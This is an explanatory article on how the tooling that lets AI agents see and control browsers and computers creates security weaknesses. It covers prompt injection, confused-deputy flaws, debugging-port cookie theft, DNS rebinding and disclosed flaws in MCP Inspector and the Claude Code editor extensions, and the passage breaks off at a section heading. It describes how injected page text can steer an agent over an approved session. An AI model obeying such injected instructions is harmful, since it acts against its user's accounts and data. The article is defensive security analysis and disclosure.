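# How the tools that let AI agents observe and control computers create security weaknesses

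## What is agent instrumentation, and how can it add to an attack surface?

Agent instrumentation is tooling that developers add to a computer system so that an AI agent can observe or control it, or so that people can observe the agent. Examples include a debugging connection into a web browser, a small server that runs commands on a laptop at an agent's request, and a database that records every step the agent takes. Agents depend on such tooling, but each addition can enlarge the system's attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can send input to the system, take data from it, or make it act. During 2025 and 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed a series of cases in which instrumentation had enlarged the attack surface.

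The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal. The tools are the more important part of that definition for security.

### Why an agent needs added tooling

A language model takes in text, and often images, and puts out text. It cannot by itself open a web page, press a button or find out whether a program crashed. Software around the model has to convert the state of the browser or computer into input for the model, and convert the model's output into actions. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* (2025) describes coding agents without this software as "programming with a blindfold on", because they could not check what their code did on a web page. To address this, Google built a server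 that lets an agent inspect a live page, read its network requests and error messages, fill in forms and click buttons.

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) compares several ways to present a web page to a model, after a year of running a commercial browser agent. A screenshot preserves the layout, but models misplace their clicks on small, crowded targets such as the days in a calendar. The page's underlying code is complete but far too long. A single form field for a weight in kilograms took more than 100 lines. The accessibility tree, a stripped-down description that browsers maintain for screen readers, covered the same field in two entries, but it misses whatever the site's developers failed to label. Vardanyan's agent combines the tree with occasional screenshots. To act, the model issues a short call, such as one to type text into element 39, and the surrounding software carries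 it out.

An agent usually works in the user's own browser, with the user's logins. It would be much less useful without access to the user's mail or company systems, but anyone else who gains control of the tooling gets the same access.

### Four kinds of instrumentation

The tooling comes in four kinds, and one product often contains several.

Debugging interfaces are the oldest type of agent instrumentation. Browsers offer them so that programmers can inspect running software and change what it does; the best known is the Chrome DevTools Protocol. A program may accept debugging commands on a network port, called its debugging port. These interfaces give very wide control because their designers built them for the software's own developers.

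Local servers are programs that run on the user's computer, wait for requests and carry them out. They might read files, query a database or control a browser. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data.

Privileged browser components are extensions and built-in assistants with rights that ordinary web pages lack, such as the right to read every open tab. Agentic browsers, which have a built-in AI agent that can read pages and act on them, depend on these components. Injected scripts, which are code that a tool places inside a web page to read or change it, belong in the same group.

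Some monitoring systems collect telemetry, which is the errors, logs and measurements that running software reports about itself. Agents read it to diagnose faults. They account for nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries at the monitoring company Honeycomb, according to the company's Austin Parker in the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's July release announcement. Other monitoring systems record what the agent does and store it as a trace, which contains its prompts, model replies and tool calls.

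### How an MCP client and server exchange messages

By July 2026, developers were downloading the main Model Context Protocol (MCP) software kits close to half a billion times a month, by the project's count. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in the standard. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a coding assistant. It creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server, the program that offers tools or data.

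In a typical exchange, the client asks the server for a list of its tools. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. The host passes this list to the model. When the model's output selects a tool, the client sends the server a request with the tool's name and arguments, the server does the work and returns a result, and the host adds the result to the text the model processes next. This creates a security risk because, as *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out, the model treats tool descriptions and retrieved contents as trusted context before it writes the arguments of its next call. Text from a server can therefore change what the agent does.

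The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions and the opening handshake, so every request is now self-contained. Cases from before that month involve the older form, in which the client and server used the handshake to agree on a protocol version and a set of features, but not to verify the client's identity.

Who can reach a server depends on how messages travel. In the simplest arrangement, the host starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages through its standard input and output. The server then runs with the user's rights and can access the user's files, but it has no network address. In the other arrangement, the server listens for web requests, either on the internet or on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) states that these servers *must* check the Origin header, a field that identifies the website a browser request comes from.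 They *should* authenticate every connection and, when running locally, *should* accept connections only from the same computer. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, so a server can take commands without any proof of identity and still conform.

### Origins, localhost and cross-site scripting

A browser may have a bank's page and a stranger's forum post open at once. To keep them separate, it assigns each page an origin, which is the combination of scheme (such as http or https), host and port. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* explains that the policy blocks a page from one origin from reading resources from another.

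Under the general rule in W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, one origin may broadly send information to another but may not receive information from it. Sending is allowed because banning it would also ban links between sites. A hostile page can therefore often send a request to another server, even though it cannot read the reply. If the server acts on the request, sending it may be enough to cause harm.

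Localhost, also called the loopback address, is the address a computer uses to reach services running on itself. MDN's *Local network access* notes that it leads to a different target on every device. Other machines can't connect to a service that listens only on localhost, but scripts on any web page the user opens can send requests to it, because the browser runs them on the user's computer. Browsers that support the newer local-network rules ask the user for permission before a website may send such requests.

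Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker run a script as if it belonged to a trusted website. It arises when a site puts outside input into a page without making sure that the browser will not execute it. According to MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, the attacker's script can then do anything the site's own code can do, including sending requests with the visitor's credentials. Browsers treat scripts that a site loads on purpose the same way. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a Berkeley textbook chapter, explains that a script takes the origin of the page that loads it, regardless of who wrote it. A monitoring script that a company adds to its pages therefore has the same privileges as the pages' own code.

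The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but an agent can read a message in one tab and type into another, just as the user could. Vardanyan reports that several security vendors found AI browsers crossing the policy's boundaries this way, acting on one site after another on the user's behalf.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that places text in material an AI model reads so that the model follows the text as an instruction. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *prompt injection*, says the attack exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the attack works because current models do not enforce a security boundary inside a prompt. The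 model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's web comment as one stretch of text.

That title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a website ends up as a command to its database. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate. Prompt injection may never be fully preventable in that way, according to the NCSC's warning quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

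Vardanyan argues that filters that look for hostile text make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate any class of attack, and that even a 1% success rate is too high for an agent with access to someone's bank and email. Vardanyan would instead build specialised agents whose limits are enforced by ordinary program code. As the founder of a browser-agent company, Vardanyan has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the NCSC, which sells no agents, gives the same diagnosis of the models.

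### Measuring an attack surface

"Attack surface" began as an informal idea at Microsoft. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its bugs. They applied the idea to seven versions of Windows, using weights based on their own expertise. In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Manadhata and Wing (2005) described a system's exposure along three dimensions: methods, channels and data. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) superseded that report with a fuller procedure in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*.

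In this scheme, methods are code that takes in data from outside or sends data out. Channels are the means of connection, such as a network socket. Data means stored items that both the attacker and the system can access, such as a file that an attacker alters and the system later reads.

A plain count of these would mislead, because some are worth far more to an attacker than others. Manadhata and colleagues therefore weight each one by its damage potential $d$ divided by the effort $e$ it costs the attacker. They estimate the damage potential of a method from the privileges it runs with, that of a channel from its protocol and that of a data item from its type. Effort stands for the access rights that the attacker must acquire first. If $M$, $C$ and $I$ are the sets of exposed methods, channels and data items, the attack surface is a triple of sums:

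$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \frac{d(m)}{e(m)},\; \sum_{c \in C} \frac{d(c)}{e(c)},\; \sum_{i \in I} \frac{d(i)}{e(i)} \right\rangle$$

The three sums stay separate and form a triple. A larger triple means that an attacker who finds a bug will probably need less effort to exploit it and will do more damage, not that the software has more bugs. A later paper, *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011), limits the metric to comparisons between similar systems or between versions of one system. The evidence for the metric is modest and long predates AI agents. It consists of a survey of twenty system administrators and a statistical analysis of two years of Microsoft security bulletins.

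A CVE number identifies a single publicly known vulnerability, and a CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10. An open interface that works as designed may have no CVE number and still add a good deal to the attack surface.

### A laptop before and after

Suppose a developer connects an agent to the browser on a laptop. All the numbers in this example are invented. Damage potential ranges from 1 to 10. Effort is 1 if the attacker only has to publish something on the web, 2 if they have to trigger an error in the developer's application, 3 if they need a script on one particular trusted website, and 4 if they must already be running a program on the laptop.

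| Entry point | Who can reach it | What it grants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser code that runs web pages (method) | Any website the developer visits | A script confined to its own origin | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |
| Browser's web connections (channel) | Any website the developer visits | Exchange of web traffic | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Text on web pages (data) | Anyone who can publish text | Before: words on a screen. After: possible instructions to an agent with the developer's logins | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 |
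| Debugging port (channel) | Any program on the laptop | Reading and control of every tab | none | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |
| MCP server on localhost (channel) | Any program on the laptop | Use of the agent's tools | none | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |
| Message handler in the agent's extension (method) | Scripts on one trusted website | Commands to the agent | none | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 |
| Error log that the agent reads (data) | Anyone who can trigger an error in the application | Possible instructions to the agent | none | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 |

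The triple for methods, channels and data rises from ⟨2, 1, 1⟩ to ⟨4, 5, 9⟩. (A full measurement would enter the debugging port under channels and the code behind it under methods; the table counts it once.)

Now suppose the MCP server doesn't check the Origin header, and nothing else stops a website from sending it requests. Any page the developer visits can then use the server, even though the server's functions haven't changed. The effort falls from 4 to 1, so the server's contribution rises from 2 to 8 and the channels sum rises from 5 to 11.

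The metric fits agents imperfectly. It has no term for the chance that a model will ignore an injected instruction. Indirect entry points, meaning code that receives outside data through other code, are also hard to measure. Manadhata and colleagues found no tool that could trace them automatically, so their measurements were too low. Measurements of an agent would probably miss much more, because text from a web page can pass through the model and become an argument to any tool the agent has.

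### The confused deputy

Most weaknesses in agent instrumentation follow a pattern much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used its compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff later *instrumented* the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, and gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save those statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer who had no right to alter the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler, which did have that right, overwrote it.

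Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the customer and some from the company, but had no way to specify which one a given action relied on. A confused deputy is a privileged program, like this compiler, that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority for them. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the new permission.

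The staff first tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the company would give it one for the statistics file, so the compiler would have no reason to apply the company's permission to the customer's request.

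An agent's tooling is a deputy in the same sense. A local server has the user's rights but may receive a command from a web page. An extension can read every tab but may receive a message from a script that lacks that access. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide describes another case, in which an MCP server between clients and an outside service lets a malicious client obtain an authorisation code without the user's proper consent. In these cases, ordinary code can in principle check who sent a request. The model itself is harder to fix because it receives instructions and data in one stream. ITPro reports that the NCSC advises treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

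### Weaknesses that tooling creates and weaknesses that it magnifies

Instrumentation can add to an attack surface by creating a new weakness or by magnifying an existing one, and public discussion of particular cases often fails to distinguish the two. A developer creates a weakness by opening a debugging port that accepts commands from any program on the machine. A compromised or misconfigured MCP server can magnify one. Padilla calls such a server an "amplifier" because it can turn an attacker's influence over some text into actions by a machine. In the laptop table, created weaknesses appear as new rows, and magnified ones, such as the text on web pages, appear as existing rows with higher numbers.

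One way to see what instrumentation adds to an attack surface is to compare what an attacker could do with and without it. Take an XSS flaw on a website that an agent's extension trusts. Without the extension, the attacker can read and change what the visitor has on that one site. With it, the attacker may also be able to command an agent that works across every site where the visitor has an account. The website's owner and the extension's maker may each have grounds to tell the other to fix the problem, since the flaw is in the website but the extension gives the attacker access to other sites.

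If the website's owner removes the XSS flaw, this attack stops, but the next flaw on the same site will have the same reach. If the extension's maker instead stops accepting commands from the site, or accepts only harmless ones, a future flaw on the site will again affect only that site.

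## What can an agent do through a browser's debugging interface, and who else can use it?

The Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) lets an outside program do almost anything in a browser that the user could do, and several things the user could not. Chrome's developer tools, the panel programmers use to inspect web pages, run on this protocol, and many AI agents now use it too. Nothing in a CDP message distinguishes an agent from a test script or an attacker, so the safety of the interface depends mostly on who can connect to it and what the browser contains when they do.

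### How a client controls the browser

Google's *Chrome DevTools Protocol* divides the interface into domains, each covering one part of the browser, such as network traffic or the structure of a page. Each domain defines commands that the client sends and events that the browser sends back when something happens. Both are short messages in JSON, a common text format for data.

The client is whichever program is used to control the browser. It connects to the browser and requests a list of targets, which are the tabs, embedded frames and background scripts it could debug. For each tab, the list gives the title, the web address and a second address for connecting to the tab. The client attaches to one target and receives a session number, which directs its later commands only to that target. It then sends commands, reads the replies and listens for events.

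An agent investigating why a form's "Submit" button does nothing can use the debugging interface to list the open tabs, attach to the one with the form, click the button, and watch the network events for a server error. Chrome has accepted several clients at once since version 63, so the agent's connection does not stop another program from connecting.

*Chrowned by an Extension* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2023) lists many things a program can do through the debugging interface. The program can run scripts in a page, read and change the page's contents, take screenshots, intercept and alter network traffic, and let a site use the camera or the user's location without asking the user. It can also read, edit or delete any cookie in the browser. Cookies matter most to a thief because a website stores one in the browser after a login and treats whoever presents it as the logged-in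 user. A stolen cookie can therefore often replace both the password and the code from the user's phone.

The same-origin policy doesn't restrict any of this, because it applies to scripts inside pages and a CDP client is outside all of them. When the client has the browser run a script in the bank's tab, the script runs with the bank's origin, so under the policy the bank's page is reading its own data. The client can then do the same in the mail tab and combine the results. Access to cookies is even broader. Moreno and colleagues could read every cookie in the browser while attached to a single unrelated tab. They don't treat such powers as a defect in a debugger, which needs them, but the powers become a security problem when a browser carelessly exposes them to other software.

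### Ports, pipes and extensions

Programs traditionally connect to Chrome's debugging interface through a debugging port. When someone starts Chrome with an extra setting in the launch command, it accepts Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) connections on localhost. Google's description of the connection includes no password or key, so any program on the computer that can reach the port can request the list of tabs and attach to one.

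Web pages have a harder time connecting to the debugging port than ordinary programs do. Zhang (2023), in *ChromeDriver 111.0.5563.19 unable to establish connection to chrome*, posted an error log in which a beta version of Chrome refused a debugging connection from a legitimate testing tool because the connection's origin was not on an allowlist. Browsers label a page's connections with the page's origin, so the port can check it against the list. An ordinary program doesn't have to supply an origin, so this check does little against malware.

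A debugging pipe carries the same messages over a private channel between Chrome and the program that started it. An MCP host can similarly start a server and talk to it through standard input and output. The pipe has no network address, so an unrelated program can't connect to it later. This makes an agent's own session safer, but it doesn't protect against a malicious program that starts Chrome itself, because that program then controls the pipe.

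Extensions can't choose Chrome's startup switches, but Google's *chrome.debugger* explains that an extension that declares the "debugger" permission can list targets, attach to them and send CDP commands from inside the running browser. Perplexity's agentic browser, Comet, relies on this interface. Unlike a port or pipe, it needs no special launch, and the extension already runs in the user's everyday profile, with the user's logins.

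Google offers extensions a reduced version of the protocol "for security reasons". The current documentation lists 27 available domains, including those for running scripts, watching the network and reading stored data, but not the one that Moreno and colleagues used to grant camera and microphone access. While an extension is debugging a tab, Chrome shows a banner across all open tabs.

### What a malicious extension could reach

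*Chrowned by an Extension* predates the current wave of browser agents and is now mainly useful as a record of how a debugging interface acquired weaknesses. In June 2022 Moreno and colleagues counted at least 434 extensions in the Chrome Web Store that had the debugger permission. They then read the source code of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome, Edge, Brave and Opera are built, and compared the debugger interface with the security checklist that Chromium's developers use. Wherever a check seemed to be missing, they wrote an extension to test whether an attacker could exploit the gap.

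Researchers found six weaknesses and reproduced them in all major Chromium browsers. Two required only that the user install a malicious extension, which could come from the official store. Most of the others required the user to load an extension by hand from outside the store, using a feature meant for developers.

| What a malicious extension could do | What happened to the finding |
|---|---|
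| List all open tabs, including those in private windows, and all running extensions, with no banner | Google fixed it in version 102 (May 2022) |
| Read and control tabs in private windows without permission to run there | Google fixed it in version 102 (May 2022) |
| Rewrite the browser's security warnings or click through them | Google fixed it in version 103, as CVE-2022-2164 |
| Run scripts on internal pages such as the settings, and read saved card details there | Still open in early 2023; Chrome 139 later removed one of two routes |
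| Control other extensions, including password managers | Still open in early 2023; Chrome 139 later removed the switch behind it, but added a related one |
| Attach to the browser as a whole, and so to any tab or extension | Google classed one report as "not-a-security-bug" and merged another with the finding above |

NVD's *CVE-2022-2164 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms the fix in version 103.

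Moreno and colleagues traced the weaknesses to design decisions rather than coding errors. Until Chromium 70, for example, the debugger could not attach to the browser's security warnings. Chromium's developers then allowed it so that Lighthouse, Google's tool for testing web pages, would not lose its connection when a site had no offline support. Similarly, Hardy's compiler at Tymshare received a new permission so that it could collect statistics. In two other findings, Chromium gave extra rights to particular Google extensions but recognised them only by an identifier, without verifying a signature.

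The later changes came from a campaign against malware. Chen (2025), in *PSA*, announced for Chrome's counter-abuse team that Chrome 139 would drop the switch that let extensions run on internal pages, because people commonly abused it to load unwanted software. Chen also introduced a replacement switch that covers only extension pages, but did not say whether it would apply to the debugger interface. Chromium and Chrome for Testing, a build for automated tests, keep the old switch. Users can also still load an extension by hand, and Dunk (2025) wrote in *RFC* that the Chrome team had no plans to remove the button for doing so. Neither notice mentions the identifier check. Three of the six findings therefore have clear fixes, while the announced remedies for the other three are partial at best.

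The fixes also left the permission in place, and an extension that holds it can still read the user's ordinary tabs, by design. In 2023 the installation prompt said only that the extension would have access to the "page debugger backend", a phrase that probably meant little to most users. The banner had a cancel button, but an extension could reattach immediately after the user pressed it. Moreno and colleagues recommended a separate permission for each domain and a consent dialog whenever an extension tries to attach. Members of the Chromium team had considered limiting the interface to people who turn on developer mode, but dropped the idea because it would have hurt legitimate developers.

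### Why Chrome 136 closed the default profile

Google restricted the port and pipe in response to infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and cookies from a victim's computer. Chrome on Windows used to protect cookies with a system service that kept out other users of the machine but not other programs run by the same user, such as infostealers.

Google (2024) introduced App-Bound Encryption in Chrome 127 to address this, beginning with cookies. When Chrome saves a cookie, a service with system privileges writes Chrome's identity into the encrypted data. When a program later asks for decryption, the service refuses if the program doesn't match that identity. Malware then has to gain system privileges or insert code into Chrome, and antivirus software is more likely to notice either one. Google presented this as a way to make theft harder and more noticeable. *Katz and Mouse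 Game*, an analysis by the security company Elastic, judged that the scheme was not a complete solution but thought it had pushed malware authors into behaviour that defenders could spot more easily.

App-Bound Encryption had to let Chrome read its own cookies, so a program with debugging access could request them through Chrome. Chrome would pass the identity check, decrypt the cookies and return them. The encryption worked as designed, and Chrome was the confused deputy. Harris wrote in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (2025) that people had discussed this form of theft since 2018 and that Google saw more of it once App-Bound Encryption was in place. Harris also reported a "substantial reduction" in the account hijacking that the encryption was meant to stop, but gave no figures for either trend.

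In the same March 2025 post, Harris announced that Chrome 136 would ignore both the port switch and the pipe switch for the default data directory, the folder that holds the user's normal profile, with its cookies, passwords and history. Anyone debugging Chrome through these switches has to specify a different folder.

A browser that starts in a fresh folder has none of the user's logins, so a client that connects to it finds no cookies worth stealing. Moving the user's cookie file into the new folder would not help a thief either. According to Harris's post, Chrome uses a different encryption key for a non-standard folder, so it could not read a cookie file encrypted with the normal profile's key.

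The change reduces the damage someone can do through the debugging port, but it doesn't make the port harder to reach. In the laptop example, which uses invented figures, the port had a damage potential of 8 and an effort of 4, so it contributed 2 to the attack surface. If a separate profile with no logins lowers the damage potential to 2, the contribution falls to 0.5. It rises again if the developer logs in to company mail in that profile, because any program that can reach the port can then reach the mail. The change doesn't apply to Chrome for Testing, so its users have to keep their real accounts out of it themselves.

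### How agents regained the live session

Google's Chrome DevTools MCP server, released in September 2025, turns an agent's tool calls into actions in Chrome. Its readme, *Chrome DevTools for agents*, lists 45 tools, including some that upload files, run scripts in a page or install extensions. The readme warns that connected clients can "inspect, debug, and modify any data in the browser".

The server normally follows the arrangement that Chrome 136 requires. According to Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents*, it starts a new Chrome instance with its own profile by default. The profile persists between runs unless the user asks for a temporary one, so if someone logs in to a site for one task, the browser will usually still be logged in for the next.

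A separate profile is a nuisance when the bug is on a page behind a login. Company dashboards often require single sign-on or a private network, and agents that try to log in often fail. In December 2025, Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) announced that the server could now attach to the browser the user already had open, a feature many users had requested. The agent gets access to the user's tabs and logins and can continue from where the user left off. For example, a programmer can select a failed network request and ask the agent to investigate it.

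This gave agents access to the same profile that Google had closed to the debugging switches nine months earlier, but with safeguards that malware using the old switches did not have to get past. Remote debugging is off in Chrome until the user enables it on an internal page, and the option in the MCP server is also off by default. Each time the server requests a session, Chrome shows a dialog and waits for the user to allow it. During the session, Chrome displays a banner at the top of the window saying that automated test software is controlling it.

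The feature arrived in Chrome 144, which reached stable release on January 13, 2026, according to Google's *Chrome 144* (2026). An early copy of Google's post gave the version as Chrome 145, then in the Canary test channel, but a later copy corrected it to 144. Google's notes on the developer tools in Chrome 144 also list the feature as part of that release, and the setup guides ask for version 144 or newer.

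Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* warns that the agent "has access to all data in your browser profile", including open tabs, cookies and whatever sites have stored there, and advises using the feature only with trusted agents. The guide adds that the server runs locally and sends no browser data to Google. That assurance doesn't cover the agent's host, which passes the results of tool calls to a language model that often runs on another company's computers.

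Even an agent the user trusts can do harm, because the user approves only the connection, not the actions that follow. Once the user clicks "Allow", the agent can read one page and act on another. If a page contains a prompt injection and the model follows it, the resulting commands arrive over the approved connection. The banner stays up throughout, but it looks the same whether the agent is fixing a button or forwarding someone's mail. In a fresh profile, the same injection would give an attacker access to few accounts, if any.

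Google's *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (May 2026) describes a separate sandboxed browser as the usual arrangement and the live connection as a way to hand over a session. Google warns in its setup guide that an agent connected to a logged-in browser "can effectively act on your behalf".

### What the restriction is still worth

In *Return of the Cookie Monster*, written for the security company SpecterOps, Gomez (2026) showed that software already running on a Windows computer can still obtain debugging access to the user's live Chrome or Edge session. *Chrome DevTools Technique Enables Authenticated Session Hijacking in Live Windows Browsers* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that the technique exploits no vulnerability in either browser, and that it is a narrower danger than a remotely exploitable flaw because the attacker must already have access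 to the computer.

The finding shows that local programs, including the infostealers Google wanted to stop, can still reach the user's profile. But the Chrome 136 change does seem to have made attacks harder, which is all Harris had promised. Before Chrome 136, a program could get at the user's cookies by starting Chrome with a documented switch. The remaining route takes more skill, and SpecterOps published signs of it that defenders can look for. In the terms of Manadhata and colleagues, the effort has risen while the damage potential has stayed the same, so the attack surface is smaller.

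It is hard to say how much smaller. The reduction that Harris reported and Elastic's favourable judgement both concern App-Bound Encryption, so neither measures the effect of Chrome 136. The case for that later change rests on plausible reasoning that it makes theft harder for attackers, but a count of thefts before and after would be much better evidence.

Newer defences against cookie theft make the victim's live session more attractive to attackers. Hackread's *Google Chrome Update Disrupts Infostealer Cookie Theft* describes Device Bound Session Credentials, which Google added to Chrome 146 on Windows. They use keys held in the computer's hardware to stop thieves from using stolen session cookies. Gomez notes that it is sometimes easier to use the victim's own browser instead, as an AI agent would. An attacker who controls that browser does not need to move the cookies, because it is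 already logged in on the right machine.

The separate profile therefore protects someone who uses an agent better than the dialog does. The dialog applies only to clients that ask for access through the official route. A profile that holds only the logins a task needs limits what any client can do through it, whether it is a trusted agent, an agent influenced by a hostile page, or malware that connects without asking.

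## How can a website reach an agent tool that listens only on the user's own computer?

Other machines cannot connect to an agent tool that listens only on localhost, but scripts on web pages open in the user's browser can. The browser is a local program, so their requests come from the user's own computer, as the agent's do. A server that trusts every local request will therefore also carry out commands from an untrusted website.

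Websites contacted local services long before AI agents existed. Some login systems look for a helper program on the user's computer, and the Plex website connects to media servers in people's homes. Van Ieperen (2026) crawled 45,000 popular websites for a master's thesis, *Local Network Access Standard*, and found bot-detection scripts that sent requests to Chrome's usual debugging port. An earlier study found no requests to that port in its crawls from 2020 and 2021. The scripts were probably looking for automated browsers, so some ordinary sites already check for an interface that agents use.

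### DNS rebinding, 0.0.0.0 and WebSockets

Under the same-origin policy, a page can often send a request to localhost but can't read the reply. For some types of request, the browser first checks whether the server accepts requests from the page's origin. A local server that refuses other origins, and does nothing harmful in response to requests sent without this check, is fairly safe from an ordinary page, but attackers have several ways around this protection.

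DNS rebinding works because an origin contains a site's name but not its numeric address. DNS translates names into addresses, and the owner of a domain controls the answers for that domain. When the victim opens the attacker's page, DNS gives the address of the attacker's web server, and the browser keeps that answer only briefly. When the page's script later contacts the same name, DNS gives a local address. The scheme, host and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the local service as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read its replies. Van Ieperen cites a 2017 case in which a researcher showed that a website could use rebinding to reconfigure the file-sharing program Transmission and run commands on the user's computer.

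The local server can detect the trick because the browser's request still carries the attacker's domain name in its Host header, the field that names the site the browser is trying to reach. A server that accepts only its own names in that header will refuse the request.

A website may also be able to reach the tool through the address 0.0.0.0. Requests sent there should go nowhere, but some operating systems deliver them to the computer itself, and browser restrictions on local addresses had not covered this address. The security company Oligo publicised the flaw in 2024. SC Magazine's *0.0.0.0 Day browser flaw enables malicious requests to local networks* reported that Google planned to block the address completely by Chromium 133, and that Apple and Mozilla were making their own changes. In June 2025, however, Oligo's Avi Lumelsky wrote in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*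 that Chromium and Firefox were still vulnerable.

WebSockets are connections that stay open so that a page and a server can send each other messages at any time. The same-origin policy doesn't restrict them, so a page can open a WebSocket to a server of another origin and read whatever comes back, unless the server rejects the connection. The browser sends the page's origin to the server, but the server has to check it. Chrome's debugging port makes this check, but many local tools have not.

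### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. Tenable, a security company, counted more than 38,000 downloads a week in 2025. Some developers ran it without choosing to, because a command in the official quickstart guide for Python started it by default.

The Inspector consists of a web page, where the developer can view and try out a server's tools, and a proxy, a program that passes messages between the page and the MCP server. Many MCP servers run as child processes, which a web page can't start. The page therefore sent the proxy the command to launch the server, and the proxy ran it with the developer's rights.

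Before version 0.14.1, the Inspector's proxy ran commands for any caller, without requiring a password or token. It also indicated to browsers that it accepted requests from every origin. If a developer opened a hostile page while the Inspector was running, the page's script could have the proxy run a command of the attacker's choice and take over the computer. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the missing authentication a CVSS score of 9.4.

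Lumelsky demonstrated the attack through 0.0.0.0 and described DNS rebinding as an alternative. Tenable needed neither, because the proxy also answered requests that websites sent to the ordinary loopback address, so a browser fix for 0.0.0.0 would not have protected the Inspector's users.

According to Tenable, the proxy listened on every network interface by default, so anyone on the same network could send it commands directly, without going through a browser. Lumelsky also found copies of the Inspector that were reachable from the open internet.

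Anthropic received the first report of the flaw on March 26, 2025, probably from Rémy Marot of Tenable, whom GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits with finding it. Oligo reported the flaw independently on April 18 and learned that Anthropic was already working on a fix. The fix came out 79 days after the first report, on June 13, according to Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), an analysis of a related flaw.

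Since version 0.14.1, the proxy by default listens only on localhost and accepts requests from web pages only if they come from the Inspector's own page. It also requires a session token, a random string that a hostile website doesn't know. The proxy creates the token at startup and includes it in the link that opens the page. Developers can still turn off authentication with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

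These checks work only if the Inspector's own page is safe. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* describes a later XSS flaw, which version 0.16.6 fixed. If a developer connected the Inspector to an untrusted MCP server, the server could inject a script into the Inspector's page and use the proxy to run commands on the developer's computer. The new checks gave little protection because the script had the page's origin and could use the page's connection to the proxy.

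### The Claude Code editor extensions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a terminal window. Its extensions for code editors start a local MCP server that lets the agent see which files are open, what text the developer has selected and which errors the editor has found.

The server communicated over a WebSocket on localhost. Datadog Security Labs points out that MCP does not specify WebSockets as a transport, so the standard's rule about checking the Origin header for web requests did not directly cover this server. The server did not authenticate callers or check their origin, so any website the developer visited could connect to it. The port number varied, but a script could find it by trying many ports.

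The public accounts differ on what an attacker could do next. Anthropic's official advisory, which appears in the same database as OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), gives different limits for different editors:

| Editor | What a hostile website could do |
|---|---|
| VS Code and editors derived from it, such as Cursor and Windsurf | Read any file, list the open files, and receive the developer's selections and the editor's error reports. Run code only if the developer had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt |
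| JetBrains editors, such as IntelliJ and PyCharm | Receive the developer's selections, a list of open files and a list of syntax errors |

(A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines text with code the reader can run.)

Datadog Security Labs describes the flaw more broadly, as "potentially enabling remote command execution". It lists running code in notebooks as one of the things an attacker could do, but doesn't mention the prompt. It also says the attack needs no user interaction beyond visiting a website.

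Their demonstration fits the narrower account better. In it, a website connects to the extension, lists its tools and reads a file the researchers prepared, but doesn't run any code. The statement about user interaction is therefore correct for reading files but too broad for running code. Anthropic has an interest in making its flaw look small, but Datadog's researchers present no evidence against the limits in the advisory. Reading files alone is serious enough to justify the CVSS score of 8.8. Developers often keep cloud account keys in ordinary files, and someone who steals one can use it without running anything on the developer's computer.

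Anthropic released a patch on June 13, 2025, the same day as the Inspector fix, and ten days later published the advisory, which doesn't say when the flaw was first reported. Datadog Security Labs worked out the fix by comparing the packages before and after the patch. The extension now stores an access token in a local file that websites can't read, and Claude Code presents the token when it connects. Anthropic also removed the vulnerable versions from the extension stores. The update installed automatically, but developers had to restart their editors before it took effect.

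### Servers that listen to the whole network

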